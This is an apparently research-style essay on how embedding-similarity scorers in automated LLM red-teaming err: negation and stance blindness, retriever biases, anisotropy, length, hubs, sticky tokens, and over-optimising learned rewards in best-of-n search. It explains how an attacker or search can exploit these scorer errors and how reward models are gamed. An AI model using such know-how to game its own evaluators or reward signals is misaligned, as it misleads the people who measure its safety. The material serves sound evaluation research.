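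People rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. The encoder bge-large-en-v1.5 gave this paraphrase a cosine of 0.89 and the negation 0.94. Cao tried nine encoders on the example, and eight scored the negation as closer than the paraphrase, while one scored them equally.

bge-large-en-v1.5 is the default encoder in Chen and colleagues' harm reward, and both cosines are well above the 0.7 at which their attacker stops. On a separate set of close paraphrases, it preferred the paraphrase to the negation 79.8% of the time. Zymet and colleagues' encoder, which Cao included as an older baseline, did so 71.5% of the time.

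In a harder test, the model must pick which of three sentences keeps the original meaning when the options combine negations with antonyms. bge-large-en-v1.5 scored 64.7%, while the older baseline scored 31.3%, slightly worse than guessing. An encoder built on a language model with 7 billion parameters reached 81.8%, but two others built on language models did no better than the smaller encoders.

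### Topic and stance

A text can reverse another's position without containing the word "not". In an example from Truong and colleagues, all-mpnet-base-v2 gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. After retraining, the first score fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested this on a larger scale. They gave encoders a claim with an instruction to find arguments for or against it, then checked which arguments had the closest embeddings. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of their three encoders, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that specified the side, such as "supporting", changed the query's cosine similarity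 to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

Sparacino and colleagues then trained the encoder contrastively, with opposing arguments about the same claim serving as the unpaired texts. The wrong-side share fell to 2%. But on another dataset, the share of arguments that took the requested side on some other topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, which they call topical collapse. This is what one would expect from Robinson and colleagues' second theorem, because topic no longer helped to tell the texts apart.

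Mixing unpaired texts on other topics back into the training partly fixed this for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For Instructor-XL, another encoder, the same change raised the wrong-side share back from 17.5% to 31.4%. Some encoders may not have the capacity to represent both well.

### What dense retrievers prefer

A dense retriever is a search system that ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's embedding. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such systems rank documents by whether they answer the question or by something easier to detect. They took encyclopedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, and turned the facts into questions such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?". For each question, they built two documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores. Every test used 250 questions.

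In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer:

| Preference | Document that scored higher | Document that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | Uses the same form of the name as the question | Uses another form of the name |
| Repetition | Adds two sentences that mention the name | Adds two sentences that don't |
| Early position | Has the answer at the start | Has the answer at the end |
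| Brevity | Consists of the answering sentence alone | Continues with the rest of the article |

Fayyaz and colleagues measured these preferences by dividing the average difference in score by its standard error. In a test of this size, a result above 1.97 or below -1.97 is unlikely to be due to chance. When the question used the short form of a name, the results for literal matches were 14.4 and 16.6 for two of the main retrievers.

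In another test, only one document contained the answer. Retrievers trained on real questions with labelled answers generally preferred that document, but often less consistently than they preferred the features in the table. The original version of the retriever Contriever preferred the document without the answer. It was trained on pairs of segments from the same document, which can teach a model to recognize a shared topic but not whether one text answers another.

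Finally, the researchers tested these preferences together. One document repeated the name from the question twice, then mentioned it in a sentence that didn't answer the question. The other had the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. The eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. When the researchers added a sentence with a false answer to the first document, the retrievers scored that document higher every time.

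This setup was deliberately harsh. A document that is mostly about something else is a poor search result even if it contains the answer, and few real searches would involve such a choice. But an automated red-teamer that searches for the highest score may end up with texts as odd as these.

The contrastive loss can't explain all of these preferences. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that brevity helps because the encoder has to compress a whole document into one embedding, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. They cite earlier work that traced the preference for early position to contrastive training and found that later training on search data strengthened it.

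### Encoded but underweighted

Cao's study suggests that encoders fail on negation because its trace in their embeddings is too faint to affect the cosine, not because it is absent. Giving more weight to the embedding entries that respond to negation, without retraining the encoder, raised average accuracy on the harder test from 59.2% to 73.7%, using weights derived from only 200 examples. Reweighting could not have recovered this information if the embeddings had lost it.

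Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that the usual comparison of negations with paraphrases also compares small edits with large ones, because negating a sentence changes a word or two while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. In his examples, a reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a full restatement about 6%. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 direct comparisons. When he matched the amount of shared wording, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

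When wording was matched, the two best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well. A randomly chosen paraphrase had a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder and task, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the two encoders belongs to the same BGE family as Chen and colleagues' default. But each comparison used only ten examples of each kind, labelled by a single annotator.

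Frias also tested a working system that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", a pair with a cosine of 0.96. Its encoder did no better than chance even when wording was matched, so this failure is weak evidence about the best encoders. The encoder had more trouble with changed quantities, and with "must" weakened to "should", than with negation.

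Encoders that handle both images and text provide similar evidence. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion's safety filter. They found that pairs of phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog" rank images in almost the same order. The word "no" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the object's name affects the cosine much more. When they amplified the part of the embedding that the name doesn't account for, the chance that an image without the object outranked one with it rose from 12% to about 66%.

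This didn't work for "neither A nor B", where the leftover part pointed towards images containing both objects, so amplifying it couldn't help. An encoder may therefore register a negation without capturing what it means.

These results suggest that designers may be able to build a better scorer on top of existing embeddings. They don't help a scorer that uses plain cosine similarity, which gives the faint trace no extra weight.

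### The newest models

Newer encoders are larger and often start from a modern language model, but contrastive training remains common. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) introduced a family of encoders in December 2026, trained on 51 million pairs. The training combined contrastive learning with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) introduced another family the same month. The headline results for both are on search and visual documents, and a model can score well on these while handling negation poorly.

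In October 2026, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues tested two recent encoders more directly in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. The encoders were Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), which also combines distillation with contrastive losses. They had a language model edit documents to reverse one claim in each and leave the rest unchanged, which gave about 63,000 pairs of originals and edited versions. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that the new claim contradicted the old one in 90% of them, and the other in 78%.

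For a query about the topic, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original above the edited version 56.0% of the time, and the Jina model did so 52.2% of the time. The two scores typically differed by about 0.01. A keyword method, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, scored the original higher 68.8% of the time.

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that the two encoders can't reliably distinguish a document from its negated version. The percentages alone don't establish this, because a neutral query about a topic gives no reason to prefer either document. The keyword method's result doesn't show that it can process negation either, since it only counts words. Better evidence is that reversing a claim hardly changed the score, although changing one claim in a long document would have a limited effect on any embedding.

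Together with Sparacino and colleagues' results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, this suggests that a recent encoder can still rank by topic and mostly ignore stance. A designer can't assume that a large encoder, or one high on a leaderboard, avoids this problem.

### Three replies from the bakery

None of these studies compared a chatbot's replies with a harmful reference answer, so applying their findings to the bakery is an inference, and it is stronger for some replies than for others.

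Suppose the chatbot restates the request as it refuses: "I can't share the recipe for harbour cake, so I won't tell you how much butter to cream or how long to leave it in the oven." This refusal shares a topic and many words with the reference recipe, so it could score well if "can't" and "won't" affect the embedding as little as "not" does in Cao's sentences. The comparison isn't exact, because Cao's negated sentences kept almost all of the original content, while a refusal lacks the recipe's quantities and steps. A bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" would probably score low. The risk is greatest with polite, detailed refusals and with replies like the warning about laundry detergent that a keyword rule mistook for an advertisement, because a warning can share an advertisement's topic and much of its vocabulary while urging the opposite.

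An on-topic reply can also be useless. "Harbour cake is our speciality, and everyone who tries harbour cake asks for more harbour cake" resembles the document that fooled Fayyaz and colleagues' retrievers in being short and repeating the name without giving an answer. It might score lower here, because their retrievers compared documents with a brief question, and a full recipe contains far more to match. A fake recipe would be a more serious problem. One with the right ingredients in the wrong amounts would be worthless to a rival bakery, but Frias's results on changed quantities suggest that its cosine similarity to the real recipe could be very high.

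The opposite error occurs when the chatbot leaks the recipe in words that the reference answer doesn't use. It might tell the recipe as a rhyme, or mention it halfway through a long reply about the town's ferries. The biases toward literal matches, brevity and early position would all lower such a reply's similarity score. The search would then compare a leak that shares few words with the reference and a refusal that shares many. Frias's unmatched comparison had the same form, and the text with the reversed meaning came out closer every time.

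## Which errors come from the geometry of the embedding space?

An encoder can also give a high score to two texts that share neither a topic nor wording. Such errors come from how the encoder arranges its embeddings as a whole. For example, most embeddings may point in roughly the same direction, or those of long texts may lie closer together than those of short ones.

A designer could remove any of these errors that only strange strings trigger by adding a fluency requirement, which discards texts to which a language model assigns low probability. The requirement would not remove errors that ordinary prose can also trigger.

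### Embeddings that lean the same way

If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines close to 0. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots the cosines between random directions, which spread widely in 16 dimensions and bunch together as dimensions are added. In $d$ dimensions, these cosines typically differ from 0 by about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions and 0.036 for the 768 that many encoders use.

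Real embeddings tend to share a common component, a property called anisotropy. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measures it as the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of embeddings. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE-base-en-v1.5, and 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model not trained to compare sentences.

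Suppose the average embedding over a large collection of texts is (2, 0, 0). The bakery's reference recipe has the embedding (2, 0, 1), and a reply about opening hours has (2, 1, 0). They have only the shared 2 in common, but their cosine is

$$\frac{2\times2+0\times1+1\times0}{\sqrt5\times\sqrt5}=\frac45=0.8$$

Subtracting the average from both vectors leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0. A reply that gives most of the recipe, at (2, 0.6, 0.8), has a cosine of 0.96 with the reference before the subtraction and 0.8 after it.

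More generally, if $b$ is the typical cosine of unrelated texts and $c$ is the cosine of two texts after subtracting the mean, their original cosine is

$$b+(1-b)\,c$$

This is exact if, after the subtraction, the remaining vectors for all texts have the same length and are perpendicular to the mean. Real embeddings only approximate these conditions. When the conditions hold, the shared component squeezes the scores into a narrower range near the top but preserves their order. The attacker would still prefer the same replies, but more of them would pass a fixed threshold. A fluency requirement makes no difference, because every text has the shared component.

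### What a threshold of 0.7 means

In the negation study described earlier, Cao also looked at the cosines of sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity. These cosines lay between about 0.2 and 0.8 for most encoders, and between 0.6 and 1 for the E5 family. The cosines rose with the human ratings, so the encoders ranked pairs sensibly even though their absolute scores didn't match the ratings.

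A threshold of 0.7 is therefore strict for one encoder and lenient for another. The table applies the formula above to Liu and Shu's averages:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random comments | Cosine after subtracting the mean that corresponds to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.111 | 0.66 |
| BGE-base-en-v1.5 | 0.520 | 0.38 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.924 | None, because every pair passes |

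An encoder can have a high baseline and still work well. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared sentences from scientific abstracts and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The average cosine was about 0.2 for all-mpnet, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.8 for e5-large, although the three perform about equally well in practical tasks. With e5-large and a threshold of 0.7, an average pair of sentences from *Alice* would count as a match.

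The contrastive loss allows these differences because it depends only on the gaps between cosines, divided by the temperature. In the earlier example, the three answers to the bread question had cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1. Cosines of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.76 at a temperature of 0.02 give the same loss. An encoder trained at a low temperature can therefore give wrong answers a cosine of 0.8 with almost no penalty.

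A badly placed threshold does the most harm when it also determines the reported ASR, as it does for Mohammedalamen and colleagues. The ASR could then change with the encoder even if the target's replies stayed the same.

### When subtracting the mean backfires

Subtracting the mean to repair the embeddings can hide real similarity. Suppose the average is (2, 0, 0) and two bland replies lie at (2, 0.1, 0) and (2, 0, 0.1). Their cosine is 0.998. After the subtraction it is 0, because only their small differences from the average remain, and cosine similarity ignores how small they are.

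Liu and Shu found this problem in data from a well-known experiment on short stories, in which writers who had seen an idea from an AI produced stories that were more alike than those of writers without help. Raw embeddings from all three encoders confirmed this. After Liu and Shu subtracted the mean and rescaled the results to length 1, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the others with all three encoders. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so the rescaling magnified their small differences. A novelty reward that used such embeddings could give an attacker credit for producing a series of bland attacks.

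A few directions can also dominate the differences between texts, which does distort the order of the scores. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 encoders on seven datasets of human-labeled sentence pairs. In nine of the encoders, a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. GPT-2, an older language model, was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in one dimension and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

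For these nine encoders, the average rank correlation between cosines and labels was 0.324, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.417 when Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions. For the other ten encoders, the same step lowered the correlation by 0.014 because their strongest directions carried useful information. No other simple formula beat cosine similarity on these ten encoders by a meaningful margin.

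Most of the nine models were plain language models, and most of the ten models were contrastively trained encoders of the kind that red-teaming systems use. Anisotropy therefore gives designers who use such an encoder little reason to replace cosine similarity, but they need to set the threshold for that encoder.

### Cosines that training never fixed

Cosine similarity may mean very little if a model was trained to optimize something else. According to Parupudi's summary, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus argued in 2024 that cosine similarities from some linear models can be arbitrary and not unique.

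Suppose a model predicts how much a customer will like a cake by multiplying the matching entries of the customer's and the cake's embeddings and adding the results. Two cakes have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Now suppose we triple the first entry of every cake and divide the first entry of every customer by three. All the predictions stay the same, but the cakes are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The predictions are therefore no basis for preferring one cosine to the other. Liu and Shu note that the cosine depends on regularisation, the penalties that keep a model's numbers small during training.

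The contrastive loss avoids this problem because it is computed from cosines, so stretching the embeddings would change the loss. The risk is greater when a designer uses embeddings from a model trained for another purpose, as in the older method that rewarded variety using the target's own embeddings. This risk applies to fluent text as much as to any other text.

### Length

Longer texts often have embeddings that are more similar to one another. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) calls this length collapse and attributes poorer performance on long texts to it.

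To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. From 10 to 150 words, the average cosine similarity between two comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 without a steady trend. Subtracting the mean embedding didn't remove the effect for DeBERTa, whose average cosine was then 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

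This had already misled Liu, who had earlier reported that comments by conservative users of one forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to those of liberal users on another. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of that difference remained.

Length isn't the only cause, because longer texts also tend to cover more topics. Gao and colleagues worked out what happens if an encoder simply averages the embeddings of a text's $k$ sentences. If each has length 1 and $C$ is the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of sentences, the average cosine between the text and its own sentences is

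$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

This gives 0.91 for ten closely related sentences ($C=0.2$) and 0.68 for ten sentences on scattered topics ($C=0.6$). Real encoders process a text as a whole, but the predicted pattern held fairly well with bge-large.

They then lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by either repeating each one ten times or joining it to nine random others. Joining brought the embeddings together about three times as much as repetition did. A search for the nearest text still returned the original match almost every time after repetition, but only about 70% of the time when a sentence was joined to just one other, and less often when it was joined to more. For the bakery, a recipe buried in a long reply about many subjects would be harder to detect than one in a long reply about cake.

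Repetition can still distort similarity scores if the encoder was trained only on short texts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained a small encoder contrastively on questions, nearly all under 30 tokens. The cosine between a question about language processing and one about computer vision rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when each was repeated 100 times. For two questions with nearly the same meaning, it rose from 0.50 to 0.63, so the gap between the related and unrelated pairs halved.

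Xiao and colleagues trace the effect of repeating a text on its embedding to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the others. Repetition copies every token except the special one at the start, so that token loses influence. The words that already dominated the embedding gain the most influence. They also found that contrastive training had spread the embeddings evenly only for texts of the lengths used in training.

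A fluency requirement might catch a hundredfold repetition, but it wouldn't prevent the effect Liu and Shu found, because the comments they studied are ordinary prose. The bakery's chatbot could therefore score higher for a long refusal than for a short one even if neither resembles the recipe. Their experiment doesn't match this case exactly, because they shortened both texts in each pair, whereas a reference answer has a fixed length. But they also found that longer comments were closer to the common direction, which alone would raise a long reply's score.

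The direction of the effect of length isn't predictable, either. On Stack Exchange answers, length barely affected BGE, while the cosines from all-mpnet-base-v2 fell as texts grew to about 40 words. Fayyaz and colleagues' retrievers gave higher scores to short documents, although a scorer that compares a reply with a full recipe is closer to Liu and Shu's setup.

### Hubs

A hub is a text whose embedding is among the nearest neighbours of very many others. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data.

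They tend to arise near the centre of the data. For any embedding $x$ and a collection of $m$ embeddings with mean $\mu$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|x-x_i\|^2=\|x-\mu\|^2+\text{a constant}$$

The average squared distance from a point $x$ to a collection of embeddings equals its squared distance to their mean plus the spread of the collection, which is the same for every $x$. An embedding near the mean is therefore closer to the others on average. In high dimensions, distances differ so little that being slightly closer can make it a nearest neighbour of many of them.

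Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, counted how often each text appeared among the ten nearest neighbours of the others. They measured the skewness of these counts, which always average ten. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few texts have very high counts. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the skewness was 11.53 for a collection of online discussion posts but only 1.81 for news articles. Two corrections, applied together, cut the skewness for the discussion posts to 1.98 and the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 29.5% to 27.2%.

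Of the discussion posts, 268 were blank. With one encoder that Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, ten of the blank posts each appeared on more than 100 lists, while 252 appeared on none. A fluency requirement could exclude blank texts, but it wouldn't exclude an ordinary post that lies near the centre.

If one of the target's replies were a hub, it might score well against many reference answers, and the same bland text could count as a success for several goals. This may not happen, because a text can be the nearest neighbour of many others and still score below a threshold of 0.7. Natural hubs are also weaker than those an optimiser can build. In one image search test in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), a purpose-built image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, while the natural hub that ranked first most often did so for 102.

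### Sticky tokens

Some tokens distort an embedding when a text contains several copies of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, call them sticky tokens, because they pull the similarity of two sentences towards a typical value. That value, $u$, is the average cosine between the embeddings of all the tokens in the encoder's vocabulary. By their definition, a token $t$ is sticky if

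$$|\cos(s_1,\,I(s_2,t,n))-u|\le\epsilon$$

for all sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$. Here $I(s_2,t,n)$ is the second sentence after inserting $n$ copies of the token, whether at the start, at the end or in random places, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Chen, Wang and colleagues used eight copies.

Checking every token against every pair of sentences would take too long, so their detector narrows the search in four steps:

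1. It keeps only sentence pairs whose similarity is below $u$, where a sticky token should cause a clear rise.
2. It removes tokens that don't decode into readable text or that ordinary text can never produce.
3. It inserts each remaining token into five sampled pairs and computes a score. Rises in similarity increase the score, while falls reduce it, as does a token's own similarity to the sentence. The top 2% go on a shortlist.
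4. It tests the shortlisted tokens on all the pairs from the first step, with a tolerance set separately for each encoder.

The detector found 868 sticky tokens across 40 encoders, with between 2 and 103 in each. Two encoders that red-teaming systems use, bge-large-en-v1.5 and all-mpnet-base-v2, had 15 and 24. Larger encoders didn't consistently have fewer sticky tokens. About 7% of the 868 were special tokens, such as those that mark the end of a text, and 22% contained characters from outside the English alphabet. Many of the others were ordinary words or parts of words.

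A sticky token pulls similarities towards $u$, so it can lower them as well as raise them. In one encoder with a typical similarity of about 0.8, sentence pairs that started above this value tended to become less similar. There is less evidence for decreases than for increases, because the detector tests only pairs that start below $u$.

This matters for a scorer with a fixed threshold. The value of $u$ is 0.19 for all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.57 for bge-large-en-v1.5, 0.73 for e5-large and 0.78 for gte-large. With a threshold of 0.7, a strong pull could turn failures into successes for e5-large and gte-large, but would be more likely to hide a real success for the other two models.

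Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the practical damage by inserting either sticky tokens or randomly chosen normal tokens into the texts of standard benchmarks. In the worst case, on a medical search task, sticky tokens cut one encoder's score from 28.64 to 13.65, a loss of 52%, while normal tokens only lowered it to 28.48. The loss was usually much smaller. On the same task, e5-base's score fell only from 37.09 to 37.01, and in some clustering tests the normal tokens did more harm than the sticky ones.

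Sticky tokens are only partly explained. In the encoder that researchers examined most closely, these tokens drew an unusually large share of the attention, and the disturbance grew in the later layers. The researchers conjecture that anisotropy makes the effect possible.

Repeating a token eight times produces odd text even when the token is an everyday word, so a fluency requirement should remove most such cases. The tests don't show whether using the word once, in a natural sentence, would have a noticeable effect. The risk also depends on which text the scorer embeds. A harm reward embeds the target's reply, which is usually fluent. Anchors and novelty rewards embed the attacker's text, where strange strings are more likely unless the designer penalises them.

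## Why would a search find the scorer's errors instead of real harm?

An embedding scorer can rank most replies sensibly and still mislead a search, because the search keeps only the highest-scoring attempts. An attempt may score highly because the target's reply is harmful, because the scorer overrates it, or both. Each new attempt is another chance to find a reply that the scorer greatly overrates. The more the scorer's errors vary between attempts relative to the actual harm, the less a winning score reflects real harm.

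### Harm plus error

We can model an attempt's score as $S=H+E$, where $H$ is the real harm in the reply and $E$ is the scorer's error. We measure $H$ and $E$ relative to their averages, so both have a mean of zero. We also assume that they are normally distributed and independent, so knowing the harm in a reply wouldn't help predict the error.

Now predict the harm as some fraction $b$ of the score. The prediction misses by $H-bS$, and the covariance of this miss with the score is

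$$\operatorname{cov}(H-bS,\,S)=\operatorname{var}(H)-b\,[\operatorname{var}(H)+\operatorname{var}(E)]$$

This is zero when $b=\operatorname{var}(H)/[\operatorname{var}(H)+\operatorname{var}(E)]$. For normal variables like these, zero covariance implies independence, so with this $b$ the miss averages zero at every score. The expected harm of an attempt with score $s$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[H\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{var}(H)}{\operatorname{var}(H)+\operatorname{var}(E)}$$

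Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same formula and show that it holds approximately for independent errors with any distribution, as long as the errors are very small.

Suppose a search makes 1,000 attempts and keeps the best. A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, puts the highest of $n$ normal draws at about $(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$ standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 draws this is 3.24. The table works out two cases:

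| | Harm varies as much as error | Well-defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of harm | 1 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of error | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of score | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Average winning score | 4.58 | 3.31 |
| Part that is harm | 2.29 | 0.13 |
| Part that is error | 2.29 | 3.18 |
| Share that is error | 50% | 96% |

A perfect scorer would have found an attempt with a harm of 3.24 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

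The number of attempts doesn't change the shares of harm and error in the winning score. A million attempts would raise that score from 3.24 to about 4.87 standard deviations, and the harm and the error would both grow by half. Under these assumptions, more searching always finds more harm on average, but the score overstates that harm by a growing amount.

### Safer targets

Both columns of the table describe the same scorer. Suppose the bakery retrains its chatbot so that it almost never reveals anything about the recipe. The replies now differ little in harm but still differ in length, topic and wording, so the scorer's errors may vary as much as before. A scorer that worked well on the old chatbot could produce mostly errors on the new one.

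This assumes that the spread of the errors stays the same when the target changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that language-model judges are unreliable on new targets, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The spread could also shrink, for instance if the new chatbot answered every suspicious question with the same short refusal.

The normal distribution also poorly describes a well-defended target, which is more likely to give thousands of harmless replies and one real leak. If that leak closely matches the reference answer, it will score far above the other replies and the search will keep it. The 96% figure applies to a target whose replies differ only slightly in harm.

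### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula also changes if a few errors are very large. Suppose harm still has a standard deviation of 1 and the scorer is exact for most replies, but one reply in 500 contains an artifact that adds 10 to its score. The variance of the error is only about 0.2, so under the formula for normal errors, five-sixths of a high score would be harm.

A search with 10 attempts has a 2% chance of producing a reply with the artifact, so the scorer looks excellent. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 86%. If such a reply appears, it almost certainly wins, since the most harmful of the others scores only about 3.24. The winner is then typically no more harmful than the most harmful reply from two or three attempts.

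Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors like these in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. When a heavy-tailed error is added to a true value with much lighter tails, an extreme total almost always comes from the error. They proved that, if the error and the true value are independent, the average true value of attempts scoring above a threshold then approaches the average of all attempts as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the average above the threshold grows without limit instead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tails. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising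 the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage.

Real harm probably has a maximum, since a chatbot can't do worse than give away the whole recipe. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens in this case as the number of attempts grows:

| Errors | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with tails that fall exponentially | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
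| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average |
| Normal, but most variable where the true value is low | Can end up below the average |

In the first three rows, the errors are independent of the true value. The last row shows what can go wrong when they aren't. If the scorer's errors vary most among harmless replies, the highest scores will come from harmless replies, and picking a reply at random would do better. An embedding scorer could plausibly behave like this because harmless replies range from opening hours, which share nothing with the recipe, to refusals that share many of its words, such as "butter" and "oven".

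A cosine can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. But bounding the score helps only if the largest errors are small compared with the usual differences between replies' scores. If most replies have cosines within about 0.05 of one another, an artifact that adds 0.5 is as extreme as the one in the example.

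A filter may not solve the problem either. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard replies that fail a safety check and then return the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of replies pass the check by mistake and outscore every reply that passes it correctly. The system will return one of these mistakes 63% of the time with 100 replies and 99% of the time with 500. The same arithmetic would apply to a red-teamer that removes refusals by keyword and keeps the reply with the highest cosine similarity, except that the mistakes would be harmless replies.

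### Over-optimising learned rewards

The best measurements of this effect come from reward models, which developers train to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices, and then optimised replies to score highly on those smaller models.

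The true reward first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen replies has moved from the original one. For the best of $n$ replies, it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 replies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

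$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. This peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls below its starting point after $d=\alpha/\beta$. They chose this form from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 replies was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 1,000 was a remark about tornadoes, which scored much higher with the small model and much lower with the large one. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a fairly good answer about potholes, so individual questions don't follow the average curve closely.

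Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under the formula a higher score always means more true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random strings, ordinary replies and a search for high-scoring strings, and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They suspect the errors depend on the true value. Neither group tested embedding scorers, but the chatty refusal suggests how such dependence could arise, since it scores highly by restating the request, and the restatement is part of what makes it a refusal.

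Later work suggests that the decline is less common than the 2022 curves might imply. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 replies to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of replies were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of these reward models was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than a random choice for every number of programs tested.

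In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much search a reward model can support. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 replies. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under that assumption, the gain over an average reply can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence.

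For the best of 1,000 replies, the limit is about $3.4\sigma$, no matter how good the scorer is. If $\sigma$ is small because the target is well defended, a long search can't find much harm but can still find high scores. The other limit, on information, may be more serious for an embedding scorer. Its training usually includes no comparisons of harm, and it may score replies against only one reference answer.

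### What the attacker can reach

A scorer can have large errors that the attacker can't use. When the score depends on the target's reply, as in the systems of Mohammedalamen et al. and Padmakumar et al., the attacker controls only the prompt, so it can exploit an error only by getting the target to write a reply that triggers it.

An attacker can get some artifacts into a chatbot's reply more easily than others. A chatbot tends to discuss what the user asked about, often in the user's own words, so the attacker has considerable influence over the reply's topic, vocabulary and length, but much less over whether it contains eight copies of a sticky token.

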